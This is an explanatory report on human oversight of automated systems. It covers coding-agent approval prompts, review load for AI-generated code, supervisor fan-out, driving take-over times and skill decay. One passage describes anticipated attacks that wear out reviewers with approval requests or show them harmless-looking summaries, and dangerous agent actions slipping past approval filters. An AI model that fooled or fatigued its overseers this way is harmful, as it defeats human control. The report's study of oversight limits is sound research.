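Many users turn off some or all of the prompts. According to Anthropic, 25% of interactive sessions start with permission checks switched off, and 62% of users have at some time switched them off or told the agent to stop asking about shell commands. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of trouble with agents and files, and found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of these, the user had let the agent act without asking. In 31, the prompt didn't tell the user enough. For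 example, a command to run a setup script may look routine, but the prompt doesn't show what the script will do. Because the study covered only cases where something went wrong, it can't show how often automatic approval leads to harm.

People who switch off approval prompts can still supervise the system. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that new users let Claude Code run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions of experience did so in more than 40%. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns (stretches of work by the agent, typically about 45 seconds long) compared with 5% for newer users. Anthropic suggests that experienced users have moved from approving each step to watching and stepping in.

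This is plausible, but we can't tell from the interruptions whether users step in when it matters. Someone who approves each action can stop the agent by refusing approval, without interrupting it. Interruptions would therefore rise somewhat when users stopped approving each action, even if supervision got no better. The most common reason for interrupting was to give the agent missing information or corrections (32%), followed by the agent being slow or doing too much (17%). We would need to know how many harmful actions these users stopped and how many they didn't notice.

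Developers' own accounts support the idea that approval is often a habit. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents, and 64% said they often approved at least one type of action without close review. The share was 61% among developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code and 67% among the others, a gap that could easily be chance. Yet reviewing the code would not reveal some actions, such as reading a file of passwords, because they leave no trace in it.

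Knowing about the risks didn't seem to help either. Of the developers who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% often approved actions without close review, compared with 43% of those who knew of none. The difference remained after Wu and colleagues allowed for how long and how often people had used agents. Developers who inspected a list of the exact lines changed were more careful about several types of action, possibly because they had something concrete to check. The results are self-reported, and the sample wasn't representative of developers.

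In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), software practitioners described becoming less careful over time, clicking through familiar prompts and skipping reviews when they were short of time. A tool that learns from past approvals which actions to allow could treat approvals given out of fatigue as real consent, and then request approval even less often for the actions whose prompts the user had stopped reading.

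The usual remedy is to ask for approval less often, and only for actions that matter. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* describes an OpenAI system that asks for confirmation before actions with real-world consequences, requires the user to watch while it works on sensitive sites such as email, and refuses some risky tasks. Suppose a filter flags 89% of dangerous actions, as Anthropic's did in the experiment, and 1% of harmless ones (an invented figure). If one action in 1,000 is dangerous, the user would see about 11 requests per 1,000 actions instead of 1,000, and the share of requests that involve dangerous actions (the PPV) would rise from 0.1% to about 8%.

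The user could read eleven requests, but would no longer see the dangerous actions that the filter let through. Attackers could also target the filter. The Singapore document mentions work in which Google DeepMind researchers anticipate attacks that wear reviewers out with requests or show them harmless-looking summaries.

### More code than people can read

Agents also produce work faster than people can check it. Developers usually submit a change as a pull request, which a colleague can read and comment on before it is merged into the product. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) analysed records of 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests at one software company from January 2024 to April 2026. The company's head of technology had set a target of using AI to double the number of merged pull requests per engineer.

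| | Early 2025 or before | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Volume of pull requests | 1 | 3.1 |
| Number of reviewers | 1 | 1.5 |
| Pull requests that a person reviewed | 89% | 68% |
| Pull requests with a written comment from a human reviewer | about 39% | about 21% |
| Pull requests that an automated tool reviewed | about 19% | about 84% |

The load per reviewer doubled, and the typical pull request grew from 35 changed lines to 61. The share of pull requests reviewed with comments fell from 39% to 21%, but there were 3.1 times as many pull requests, so the number of commented reviews rose to about 1.7 times its earlier level, a slight increase per reviewer. He and colleagues also found that the median reviewer kept commenting on about three pull requests a month, while approvals without comment roughly doubled. Reviewers seem to have done about as much detailed reviewing as before while the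 amount of code to review grew, so the lower share may not mean that they became careless.

A reviewer who approves a change without comment may have read it carefully and found nothing wrong. The share of changes that developers later had to undo stayed flat, and the researchers found no sign of extra bug fixes soon after AI-written changes, so the quality of the code didn't obviously suffer. But both measures miss defects that nobody has noticed yet and code that will be hard to maintain. The company was also unusually keen on AI, with no limit on its tool budgets, and the researchers could not assign developers at random to use AI. The study is good evidence that human review can fail to keep up with volume, but it doesn't show that the unreviewed code was bad.

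In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 69% of developers also agreed that reading line by line can't keep up with the code that agents generate. Automated review may reduce the load, but *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), which combined a survey with interviews, did not support the claim that it eliminates the problem. The interviews suggested that large volumes of work lead people to adopt AI review.

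The same problem can arise outside software. Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025), in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, asked small groups of psychologists and computer scientists to oversee an AI that had graded student tests. The groups had 20 minutes for 82 answers, or about 15 seconds each. Participants often tried to check every answer, which they found ineffective and frustrating. They felt better about looking for the kinds of mistake the AI tended to make, or concentrating on borderline grades. This takes less time, but the overseer has to know the AI's weaknesses in advance.

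### How many systems one person can handle

Research on robots offers a way to calculate the limit. Dan Olsen and Michael Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions* (2003), proposed a measure called fan-out, the number of robots that one person can operate at once. Suppose a robot works alone for a period called the neglect time before it needs attention, and the person then spends an interaction time on it. While the first robot works alone, she can attend to others, as many as fit into its neglect time. Adding the first robot gives

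fan-out = neglect time / interaction time + 1

If a robot can work alone for 10 minutes and then needs two minutes of attention, the fan-out is 10/2 + 1 = 6. With six robots, each cycle takes 12 minutes, and the person spends all 12 attending to them. She has no time to rest or recover from a delay, and the schedule works only if no two robots need attention at the same time.

First, switching between robots reduces the number she can supervise, because she has to remember or work out what the next one is doing. If this takes half a minute each time, each interaction effectively lasts 2.5 minutes and the fan-out is 10/2.5 + 1 = 5.

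Real robots also don't take turns. The table below leaves out switching and assumes that each robot needs help at random, after 10 minutes on average, and that the help takes two minutes on average but also varies at random. (The figures come from a standard queueing model.)

| Robots | Share of time the person is busy | Average wait before help | Requests that wait more than a minute |
|---|---|---|---|
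| 2 | 32% | 20 seconds | 10% |
| 3 | 47% | 45 seconds | 21% |
| 4 | 60% | 1 minute 18 seconds | 33% |
| 6 | 81% | 2 minutes 51 seconds | 58% |

A person supervising six robots is idle for almost a fifth of the time, yet most requests wait more than a minute. The right number of robots therefore depends on the time budget, the time available to intervene before harm occurs. Six may be fine if a waiting robot only stands still, but even two may be too many if harm follows within a minute.

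The problem is even worse when requests share a cause. If a lost network connection stops all six robots at once, the last one waits 10 minutes for help. Hiring enough supervisors for the average load won't prevent this, just as a plant with a reasonable alarm rate on most days can still have a flood of alarms.

Mary Cummings and Paul Mitchell added delays like these to the formula in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs* (2008). In their simulations of unmanned aircraft, a vehicle could wait while the operator reoriented herself, dealt with other vehicles, or hadn't yet noticed that it needed her. Including these delays reduced the predicted number of vehicles one operator could control by up to 67%, and the largest delays came from operators not noticing. The reduction was still 36% with highly automated vehicles that needed the operator only for exceptions.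 So the formula is most misleading about the out-of-the-loop problem, because it assumes the person always knows which robot needs her.

An experiment by Cummings and Stephanie Guerlain, reported in *Developing Operator Capacity Estimates for Supervisory Control of Autonomous Vehicles* (2007), supports leaving some slack. Forty-two US Navy personnel redirected 8, 12 or 16 simulated missiles in flight while doing other tasks. Their performance and situation awareness were significantly worse with 16 missiles. The researchers suggested that performance declines sharply once a person is busy for more than about 70% of the time. In the example of six robots, applying that rule reduces the number to about four. The 70% rule is more useful in other settings than the number of missiles, because the missiles were highly autonomous. Someone who had to steer each vehicle could handle far fewer than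 16.

Automation that takes on more of the work when the person is busy may let one person supervise more systems. Johnson (2025), in *Teaming With Technology*, combined 35 studies of automation that adjusts how much it does. People had a lower workload (by about 0.50 standard deviations) and performed moderately better than with fixed automation or manual control. The benefits were smaller and less consistent when the automation stepped in because the person was performing badly, which some people found stressful.

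Fan-out can also mislead people who supervise AI agents. Under the formula, a developer can run more agents at once when each works alone for longer, but only if review time doesn't grow in proportion. Longer runs usually produce more code to check. If an agent works for 10 minutes and its output takes two minutes to review, the fan-out is six. If it works for 40 minutes and the review takes eight, the fan-out is still six. The easiest way to raise fan-out is to shorten the reviews, and it has no limit if the developer approves everything unread.

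### Remote support for driverless cars

Companies that run driverless taxis employ remote assistants to help when a car's software can't resolve a situation, such as a blocked street. In November 2023 Cruise, then General Motors' robotaxi company, said that its cars received remote assistance 2% to 4% of the time and that it had roughly one assistant for every 15 to 20 cars. At those rates, the formula gives a fan-out of 25 to 50. Cruise's actual staffing would have kept each assistant busy 30% to 80% of the time, roughly in line with the 70% rule.

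Waymo told a US senator in February 2026 that it had about 70 remote assistants on duty at any time for a fleet of about 3,000 cars. Each assistant therefore covered about 43 cars, or fewer if some were off the road. At 43 cars each, assistants would be busy less than 70% of the time only if each car needed help, on average, less than about 1.6% of the time.

Such a ratio works only while requests are spread out. During a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, traffic lights went dark and many Waymo cars sent confirmation requests at about the same time. Waymo said the spike created a backlog and that slow responses sometimes added to the congestion.

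These ratios are much higher than the four to six robots in the example, partly because the assistants don't monitor the driving continuously. The cars drive themselves, and the assistants answer questions when a car requests help. The frequency of these requests therefore limits how many cars each assistant can support, and a car that doesn't detect its own mistake won't send one. Hiring more assistants would shorten the queue after a power cut, but it wouldn't help with undetected mistakes unless someone also had the job of looking for them.

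## How long people take to regain control

A remote assistant may answer a stranded car within seconds, and a pilot may notice at once that the autopilot has switched off, but to regain control they must still understand the problem, choose what to do, do it, and wait for the machine to respond. The intervention works only if all of this happens within the time budget, which is the time available before harm occurs.

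Suppose, with invented numbers, that an automated car is travelling at 30 metres a second (108 km/h) when it warns the driver of a stationary lorry 200 metres ahead. She takes one second to notice the warning, 1.5 seconds to see the lorry and understand the problem, half a second to decide to brake, and one second to get her foot onto the pedal. By then the car has covered 120 metres. It needs another 75 metres to brake, so it stops five metres short of the lorry. If any one of her steps had taken half a second longer, the car would have hit the lorry at almost 40 km/h.

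Researchers usually measure take-over time up to the driver's first action on the wheel or pedals, which comes after four seconds in this example. That leaves little margin, because the car would reach the lorry in 6.7 seconds at a constant speed and braking uses up nearly all of the remaining time.

### Take-over times in driving studies

Most of the data on take-over times come from driving. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) pooled 129 studies with 4,556 participants, nearly all in simulators. The studies timed drivers from a warning or a visible event until they braked, steered or pressed a button. The 520 average take-over times, one for each experimental condition, ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, with a mean of 2.72 seconds.

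The shortest and longest times come from very different situations. In one experiment, people had to brake when they saw a red stop sign, and took 0.87 seconds on average. In another, a countdown gave drivers a minute to take over, and they took 19.8 seconds. The second group probably could have acted much faster but had no reason to.

Zhang and colleagues also looked at experiments that compared two conditions directly, which provide the best evidence of what slows people down or speeds them up.

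| Comparison | Average change in take-over time |
|---|---|
| Longer time budget instead of a shorter one | +1.35 s |
| Using a handheld device | +1.33 s |
| Visual task with the hands free, instead of no task | +0.29 s |
| Eyes closed, instead of alert with no task* | +1.19 s |
| Other traffic, instead of an empty road* | +0.49 s |
| A warning, instead of none | −0.58 s |
| Warning by sound or vibration, instead of by sight only* | −1.41 s |
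| Chance to anticipate the request* | −0.54 s |
| Second take-over, instead of the first | −1.00 s |

(Comparisons marked * come from five or fewer studies.)

Holding a phone slows people much more than looking at a fixed screen, perhaps partly because their hands have further to move. In an experiment that Zhang and colleagues cite, drivers needed more time to move their arms back to the driving position than to perceive the warning and think about it. Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Non-driving-related tasks and drivers' takeover time*, similarly found across 42 papers that tasks occupying the eyes and the mind lengthened take-over times, and that tasks also occupying the hands lengthened them more.

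Age made no consistent difference to how long people took to regain control, even in studies that compared people in their twenties with people around 70. Older drivers react more slowly in simple tests, but they may make up for this by being more cautious or less absorbed in other tasks.

### Drivers take longer when they have longer

Average take-over time was 3.95 seconds in low-urgency situations and 2.25 seconds in urgent ones. Drivers with time to spare check the mirrors or adjust their seat before they take the wheel. Take-over time therefore reflects how quickly drivers choose to act as well as how quickly they can.

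Drivers who receive more time to take over respond more slowly, but they seem to use only a little of the extra time. Sekadakis and Yannis reviewed 51 studies in *Systematic review and meta-analysis of take-over time*. In their statistical model, take-over time rises by about 0.11 seconds for each extra second of time budget. Sekadakis sets out the model in full in *Safety Assessment and Behaviour Modelling of Take-Over Dynamics in Automated Driving*. On that figure, a driver who receives 10 more seconds takes about one second longer to respond and has nearly nine more seconds left over.

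Sekadakis's model contradicts Zhang and colleagues on other points. It associates urgent requests with take-over times about 2.3 seconds longer, and heavier traffic with shorter ones. The earlier finding on urgency is more credible because it also appears in experiments where only the time budget changed. Sekadakis's model fits ten predictors to only 51 studies, and urgency and time budget overlap a lot, so its estimate for either may depend heavily on the other.

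Real drivers may be slower than these averages suggest. Of the 129 studies that Zhang and colleagues pooled, 92 tested the same people in more than one condition, so many participants had practised taking over a few minutes earlier. A driver on the road may not have done it for months. Studies also usually left out people who never responded, although they are in the most danger.

Simulator studies may overstate how long people take, because participants know they can't get hurt and may feel less pressure to hurry. Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2026), in *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*, cite 1,143 take-overs in real cars from four manufacturers and calculate an average time of 1.14 seconds. However, companies testing automated cars often employ trained drivers who expect to intervene, so this figure may not apply to someone reading the news on the way to work.

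Simulators seem to be useful for comparing conditions. Alexander Eriksson's thesis, *Control Transitions in Highly Automated Driving*, reports a correlation of 0.97 between transfers of control in a simulator and in a Tesla on the road. But the times could still differ, because two sets of times can correlate almost perfectly even when one is always twice as long as the other.

### Hands on the wheel without control

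In many studies, a take-over counts as complete when the driver turns the steering wheel by more than two degrees or presses the brake pedal more than 10% of the way down. A startled driver can do either without knowing whether there is a car in the next lane.

*Transition to manual* (Merat, Jamson and colleagues, 2014) measured what happens after the automation switches off. It analysed data from 37 experienced drivers on a simulated motorway, in a car that steered and kept its speed by itself. The automation switched off every six minutes on one drive, and on another when the driver had looked away from the centre of the road for 10 seconds or more. Each time, the person drove for a minute before the automation came back on.

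Drivers made few steering corrections for about the first 10 seconds after the automation switched off. They then made many, and the car's position in the lane varied more. Their steering settled down only after 35 to 40 seconds. When they had been looking away, their gaze also wandered for up to 40 seconds, but it was steadier when they could predict the switch-off.

The experiment shows that people may still be regaining control half a minute after they would be recorded as having regained it. But the 40 seconds aren't the time a driver needs to avoid a crash. The road had only gentle curves, no emergency required quick action, and the participants had used the simulator in two earlier studies. The two drives are also hard to compare, because one switch-off was predictable and the other happened only to people who weren't watching.

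That study measured steering and gaze, but a driver can steer steadily and look straight ahead without having understood the traffic. There is less evidence on how long drivers take to regain situation awareness. Liang and colleagues report that many experiments give distracted drivers seven seconds to take over, but that one of the studies that established this figure found low situation awareness at that point. An earlier experiment by Merat and Jamson, described in Venturer's *Literature Review of Handover Issues*, found that drivers responded immediately to the signal to take over but braked less effectively than people who had been driving manually throughout.

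The crash of Air France flight 447 in 2009 is an extreme example. The autopilot disconnected over the Atlantic, probably because the speed sensors had frozen over. According to Eriksson's account, the pilot flying announced "I have the controls" less than two seconds later and pulled the nose up. A stall warning sounded within about five seconds of the disconnection. About six seconds later, his colleague said they had lost the speed readings. The aircraft climbed until it could no longer fly, then fell. The crash, more than four minutes after the disconnection, killed all 228 people on board. The take-over was fast by the usual measure and the time budget was long, but the crew did not understand what the aircraft was doing.

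A quick take-over can be a bad sign. Sekadakis and Yannis found that shorter take-over times went with harder braking, sharper steering, less steady lane-keeping and moderately more crashes. This must be partly because dangerous situations make people both act quickly and crash more. But haste may also do some harm by itself. In an earlier version of their review, Liang and colleagues use the term "rush control" for when a driver has to act before she has finished working out what is going on.

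Sekadakis also tested a car interface that combined sights, sounds and vibrations. Drivers using it noticed the take-over request sooner than drivers with a basic interface, but took longer to complete the take-over. They also had fewer close encounters with other vehicles, so a regulator who judged the two interfaces by take-over time would have favoured the less safe one.

### Unhurried transfers

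Many transfers of control aren't emergencies. A motorway exit, for example, is predictable several minutes in advance, so the car can prompt the driver to take over well before reaching it. In *Take-over time in highly automated vehicles*, Eriksson and Stanton (2017) had 26 drivers hand over and resume control without time pressure, while either monitoring the car or reading a newspaper. The drivers took much longer to resume control than those in earlier studies, and the times were longer and more varied for those reading the newspaper. According to The Irish Times' *Slow 'takeover time' a potential hazard in driverless cars, tests show*, the times ranged from 1.9 to 25.7 seconds.

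*'Takeover time' in driverless cars crucial to safety* (University of Southampton, 2017) reports that the requests came every 30 to 45 seconds, so even the slowest drivers were in practice and must have known another was coming. Some people evidently take their time when nothing hurries them. Neville Stanton concluded that designers should accommodate the full range of response times instead of the mean or median.

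A request to take back control can also come too early. Liang and colleagues describe research suggesting that drivers who see no reason for a very early request may take it for a false alarm and ignore it.

Liang and colleagues therefore propose that the car predict how long this particular driver will need, and add a buffer:

time budget = predicted take-over time + buffer

Liang and colleagues reviewed studies in which researchers recommended time budgets of 5 to 15 seconds. Drivers took an average of 2.65 seconds to take over, which left an average buffer of 6.0 seconds within the recommended budgets. Liang and colleagues infer that the best buffer may be two to three times the take-over time. This is weak evidence for a particular number, because researchers could recommend only budgets close to those they had tested, and in several studies they had tested only two. But it suggests that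 most of a good time budget comes after the driver's first action, while she steadies the car and works out what to do next.

Predicting a driver's readiness is also difficult. A car can detect whether her hands are on the wheel, and perhaps where she is looking, but its information on whether she is paying attention is much less reliable. Errors matter most when the car predicts that a driver is ready and she isn't.

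### Failures that nobody announces

Most of these experiments begin with a warning. When automation fails without one, the response time runs from the failure and includes the time the supervisor takes to notice it. In the meta-analysis by Zhang and colleagues, the lack of a warning added only 0.58 seconds on average. That figure probably understates the problem, because it includes only people who responded, mostly to something they could see through the windscreen.

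Without a warning, noticing a fault can take longer than all the other steps combined. The operator of the hypothetical waterworks who checks the chlorine reading every half-hour will notice a stuck pump 15 minutes late on average. Switching to the spare pump might then take her 10 seconds or 60, a small difference compared with that delay. An employer who measures only how fast people respond to alarms would miss most of the delay. The Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in 2018, discussed in a later section, also gave the person supervising it no early warning.

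Some failures leave too little time for anyone to respond. According to Eriksson's thesis, a driver needs about one second to respond when the car in front suddenly brakes. If automated cars follow each other 0.3 seconds apart, even an alert driver cannot prevent a collision after a sudden failure. Eriksson concludes, much as Bainbridge did for fast industrial processes, that designers have to make such failures extremely unlikely.

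Drivers sometimes take over before the system fails. Nordhoff (2024), in *A conceptual framework for automation disengagements*, interviewed 103 users of Tesla's driver-assistance systems, which require constant supervision. Users described switching the system off when they expected it to fail, for instance in bad weather, in heavy traffic or before a difficult turn. A driver who does this needs no take-over time, because she is already in control when the trouble starts.

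We can't tell from the interviews how often this works. Nordhoff recruited people in online forums for Tesla owners, who probably know the system's weaknesses better than most drivers do, and they could describe only failures they had expected or survived. Better information from the car might help other drivers anticipate trouble. In one study that Eriksson cites, drivers who could see how reliable the automation currently was responded to a failure 1.1 seconds sooner.

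### Why a mean is a poor basis for a rule

Take-over times are skewed. Nobody can respond in less than a few tenths of a second, but there is no such limit on how slow a person can be. A simple way to describe such times is to assume that their logarithms follow a bell curve. The chance that a driver is late is then

P(late) = 1 − Φ(ln(t/m)/σ)

where t is the time budget, m is the median take-over time, σ measures how much the times vary, and Φ gives the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a given value.

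Suppose the median is three seconds (an invented figure):

| Time budget | Late if σ is 0.5 | Late if σ is 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 seconds | 50% | 50% |
| 6 seconds | 8% | 19% |
| 10 seconds | 0.8% | 7% |
| 15 seconds | 0.06% | 2% |

Allowing drivers twice the median time would still leave between one in 12 and one in five without enough time. If σ is 0.5, the mean is 3.4 seconds, and a rule that allowed only the mean would give 40% of drivers too little time. Boeing also assumed a single figure for how quickly pilots would respond to a fault on the 737 MAX, an assumption that a later section examines.

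The spread of response times matters as much as the median. For only one driver in 1,000 to be late, drivers must be given about 14 seconds if σ is 0.5 and about 36 seconds if it is 0.8, even though the median is the same in both cases.

We can check these values of σ roughly against real data. In the three experiments whose results Liang and colleagues list in detail, the means and standard deviations imply values between about 0.26 and 0.56. But within each condition, everyone faced the same situation after doing the same thing, whereas real drivers might be looking at the road, holding a phone or dozing. The 520 averages that Zhang and colleagues collected vary between conditions with a σ of 0.5, and combining this with a spread of 0.5 among drivers gives about 0.7. Experimental conditions aren't a fair sample of what happens on the road, but 0.8 seems plausible.

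The curve has two weaknesses. It treats the median as fixed, but drivers respond faster when they see that time is short, so a median from relaxed transfers would overstate how many people are late in an emergency. It also leaves out people who don't respond at all. If one driver in 500 is asleep and doesn't wake up, at least 0.2% will be late however long the time budget is. Zhang and colleagues warn that such extreme cases may cause crashes, and that nobody should use their meta-analysis to decide how long a time budget has to be.

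Analysts of nuclear accident risk use similar curves to estimate, for example, the chance that a control-room crew will diagnose a leak too late to prevent damage. One established method, HCR/ORE, uses the same formula and takes the median from simulator exercises or operators' own estimates. Simulator data can support the middle of such a curve much better than its tail. If 50 crews all respond in time, the true share of late crews could still be as high as 6% (with 95% confidence). A claim that only one crew in 1,000 will be late therefore depends mostly on the assumed shape of the curve or on somebody's judgement.

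### The ten-second limit in UN vehicle rules

UN Regulation No. 157 sets a time limit that we can compare with these data. It covers cars that drive themselves in a motorway lane, at up to 130 km/h, while the driver does something else. When the driver needs to take over, the system issues a "transition demand" and keeps driving. If she doesn't respond, the car begins slowing to a stop, but no sooner than 10 seconds after the demand unless it has a severe fault.

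Ten seconds is much longer than the average take-over time of 2.72 seconds, but with the invented median used above, between 0.8% and 7% of drivers would take longer than that. The slowest of Eriksson and Stanton's drivers took 25.7 seconds, although those drivers had no deadline. The limit therefore looks reasonable as the time for a driver to start responding, though some drivers will be late.

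A late response has milder consequences under this rule than in the lorry example, because the car brings itself to a stop. Stopping on a motorway is dangerous, but far safer than carrying on with nobody in control. The regulation also requires the car to brake or swerve by itself if a collision is imminent, without relying on the driver. At 130 km/h a car travels about 360 metres in 10 seconds, and its sensors may not detect a stopped lorry from that far away.

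The rule is weaker for drivers who do respond in time. The system is allowed to hand over control once the driver is holding the wheel and appears to be looking at the road. This rules out someone who grabs the wheel while still reading a message, but it can't establish that the driver has understood the traffic. If Merat and colleagues' results apply, a driver who responds after eight seconds may not be steering steadily until half a minute later, well after the automation has switched off. A safer rule might have the car keep helping with steering and braking for a while after the handover.

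A newer rule, UN Regulation No. 171, covers assistance systems that the driver must supervise constantly. These systems must monitor whether the driver is paying attention and warn her if she isn't. This is sensible when the system may fail without warning, because the monitoring is meant to help her notice the failure sooner.

### Minutes per case

The time a reviewer has for each benefit claim or loan application depends on how many cases her employer expects her to finish, rather than on an imminent collision, as it might for a driver. If she runs out of time, the easiest thing to do is to approve whatever the software recommended. The lack of time is much harder to spot than in a car, because no alarm goes off and the case looks finished.

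Suppose, with invented numbers, that a proper review takes a median of four minutes, and that the times vary with a σ of 0.8. A few complicated cases take so long that the mean is about 5.5 minutes. An employer who plans on four minutes per case will assign 105 cases to a seven-hour day, but reviewing them properly would take more than nine and a half hours. The reviewer will have to make up the difference, probably by reading less.

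The mean is useful here because she can save time on easy cases and spend it on hard ones. If she has an average of 5.5 minutes per case and can divide the time as she likes, she can review about 76 cases a day properly. But if 5.5 minutes is the maximum for each case, she will have to cut short about a third of them. Those will be the complicated cases, where the software may well be more likely to be wrong.

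Records of how long reviewers spend on each case can show that a review was too short. For example, a reviewer who approves a 30-page file after 15 seconds can't have read it. The records can't show that a review was careful, because a reviewer may leave a file open for 10 minutes while doing something else. A better way to set the time is to have experienced reviewers assess a sample of cases without a quota and without seeing the software's recommendation, and measure how long they take. This costs money, but unlike a car designer, an employer who finds that people need more time can usually give it to them by hiring more reviewers or sending fewer cases for review.

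## Skill loss and the effects of training

Extra time helps an overseer only if she knows what to do with it. The operator at the hypothetical waterworks first has to notice that she hasn't looked at the display for some time. She will find the fault sooner if she knows that a dirty sensor can go on showing a normal reading. When she finds the dosing pump stuck, she has to be able to dose the chlorine by hand.

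Doing the underlying task, predicting how the system fails, and managing one's own attention are three separate abilities. An experienced doctor in her first week with a new diagnostic tool can diagnose patients but can't yet predict how the tool fails. An engineer who built the tool may be able to predict its failures without being able to diagnose patients.

Training probably does least for attention. Gouraud and colleagues report estimates that people's minds wander 24% to 60% of the time. Sharpe and Tyndall argue in *The Sustained Attention Paradox* that training can't remove the limits behind the vigilance decrement, because even elite soldiers and experienced meditators have lapses. Breaks and better-designed jobs are more promising remedies for inattention, so most of the evidence on training concerns the other two abilities.

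### How fast skills fade

Skill decay is the loss of trained ability through lack of use. *Factors That Influence Skill Decay and Retention* (Arthur, Bennett and colleagues, 1998) combined 178 results from studies that tested people just after training and again after a period without practice. The average loss was 0.95 standard deviations, which means the average person on the second test did worse than about 83% of people had done on the first.

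People lost more skill on cognitive tasks, such as solving problems and making decisions (1.15), than on physical ones (0.75), and far more on tasks scored for accuracy (1.00) than on tasks scored for speed (0.32). Someone who returns to a task after a long gap may therefore still work quickly but make more mistakes, and an employer watching her could easily mistake her speed for competence.

The analysis is less informative about how long decay takes. Half of the results came from gaps of one to seven days, and only three from gaps of more than a year. The average loss was 1.52 after gaps of one to two weeks but 0.65 after one to three months. Going longer without practice doesn't restore a skill, so this must reflect differences between the tasks. About 88% of the data came from laboratories.

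*Procedural skill retention and decay* (2025) has much better data on timing, with 1,344 effect sizes from 457 reports. It estimates that people who don't use a skill lose half the accuracy they gained from training in about 6.5 months, and half the speed they gained in about 13 months. If accuracy falls in a straight line, they lose about 23% of the gain after three months, 46% after six and 92% after a year.

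These figures cover only skills that involve movement, such as inserting a breathing tube. They apply less directly to reviewing loan applications, a purely mental skill that may fade faster if Arthur and colleagues are right. The figures also describe what people lose after a course of training, and someone with 20 years of practice would probably retain more.

*A Meta-Analytic Investigation of Procedural Skill Retention and Decay* (Tatel, 2023) gives examples from medicine. In one study, only 5% of medical students could pass a test of first aid and basic life support two years after qualifying in them. In another, practising doctors were more proficient at the skills they used more often (a correlation of 0.60), although doctors may also choose to do more of what they are good at.

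Reviews disagree about whether people retain fixed sequences of steps, such as the checks before a flight, better than open-ended tasks. Arthur and colleagues found that they do, but *Factors Influencing Knowledge and Skill Decay in Organizational Training* found the opposite. Arthur and colleagues doubted their own result because most of the open-ended tasks in their data were cognitive. Whichever finding is right, an employer can provide a written checklist so that workers don't need to remember the sequence.

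### What airline pilots keep and lose

People who supervise automation usually still watch a machine do the task every day, which might preserve some of their skill. Casner, Geven and colleagues tested this in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (2014). Sixteen working Boeing 747 pilots, who averaged almost 18,000 hours of flying experience, flew a simulator with different parts of the automation switched off.

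The 16 pilots had lost little of their manual flying skill. Only two said they ever practised with both the autopilot and the flight director, which shows the pilot which way to steer, switched off. Without these aids, the pilots still mostly kept to their course, height and speed, although speed errors were common in the busy minutes after an abandoned landing.

Navigation was much worse. The pilots had all learned to navigate by radio beacons, but none of them still practised it. When they had to do without the flight computer, only one of the 16 completed the arrival, approach and abandoned landing without a significant error. Four read out a lower altitude from the chart and then didn't descend to it, and three went below the minimum safe height. The pilots could still tune the equipment and fly to a beacon. They made serious errors because they didn't check where they were and what should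 happen next, which the computer normally does for them.

The researchers also made instruments fail, after secretly disabling the warnings that would have announced this.

| Fault | Said something was wrong | Checked other instruments | Diagnosed the fault | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One altimeter lagged | 16 of 16 | 11 | 13 | 12 left their assigned altitude |
| One heading indicator was wrong | 15 of 16 | 10 | 9 | 6 left their assigned heading |
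| All airspeed readings were wrong | 16 of 16 | 15 | 15 | 15 set off the stall warning |

Almost all the pilots noticed each fault, so they would have earned nearly full marks on a test that scored only detection. But half set off the stall warning at least four times before they resolved the airspeed problem, and one did so 13 times.

The study has no comparison group of pilots who fly without automation, and nobody had tested these pilots years earlier, so it shows that their skills were weak but not that they had declined. Decline is still the likely explanation for the weak navigation skills, because all the pilots had once practised navigation a lot. The copilot in the simulator worked for the researchers and offered no help, so a real crew might have caught some of the errors.

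Pilots who reported more thoughts unrelated to the flight made more navigation errors (a correlation of 0.56) and set off more stall warnings (0.76). Casner and colleagues suggest that pilots keep their skills if they mentally follow what the automation does, and lose them if they don't. But pilots who find navigation hard may also be more prone to let their minds wander, and 16 people are too few to separate the two explanations.

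### Air France 447

The airspeed readings failed on Air France flight 447, whose stall and crash the previous section described. France's accident investigation bureau, the BEA (2012), reported in its *Final Report* that the readings were wrong for less than a minute. If the crew had roughly held the aircraft's attitude and engine power, the aircraft would have kept flying until the correct readings returned.

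Neither copilot at the controls had practised hand-flying or the unreliable-airspeed procedure at high altitude. An airliner handles differently in thin air, and the pilot flying spent the first half-minute struggling to keep the wings level. He may never have had the chance to learn to hand-fly at high altitude, and more routine hand-flying near the ground might not have taught him.

Surprise seems to have been at least as harmful. A stall warning sounded continuously for 54 seconds, and neither pilot mentioned it. The warning later stopped because the measured speed was so low that the computers rejected it. It started again when the pilot lowered the nose, which was the correct response. A crew that already understood the stall might have made sense of this, but to a crew that didn't, lowering the nose must have seemed like a mistake.

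We can't tell from one accident how much difference better training would have made. But the training would have had to cover recognising the problem without warning, because the correct response was simple once someone knew what was wrong.

### Colonoscopy with the AI switched off

Doctors may also get worse at a task they still do regularly. In a colonoscopy, a doctor looks for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can become cancerous. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that introduced AI to mark possible growths on the screen. The centres used the AI on some days and not on others. The researchers compared only examinations done without AI, from the three months before it was introduced and the three months after.

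The share of examinations in which doctors found at least one adenoma fell from 28.4% (226 of 795) to 22.4% (145 of 648). The 95% confidence interval for the fall is 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points. The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies and had 27.6 years of experience on average.

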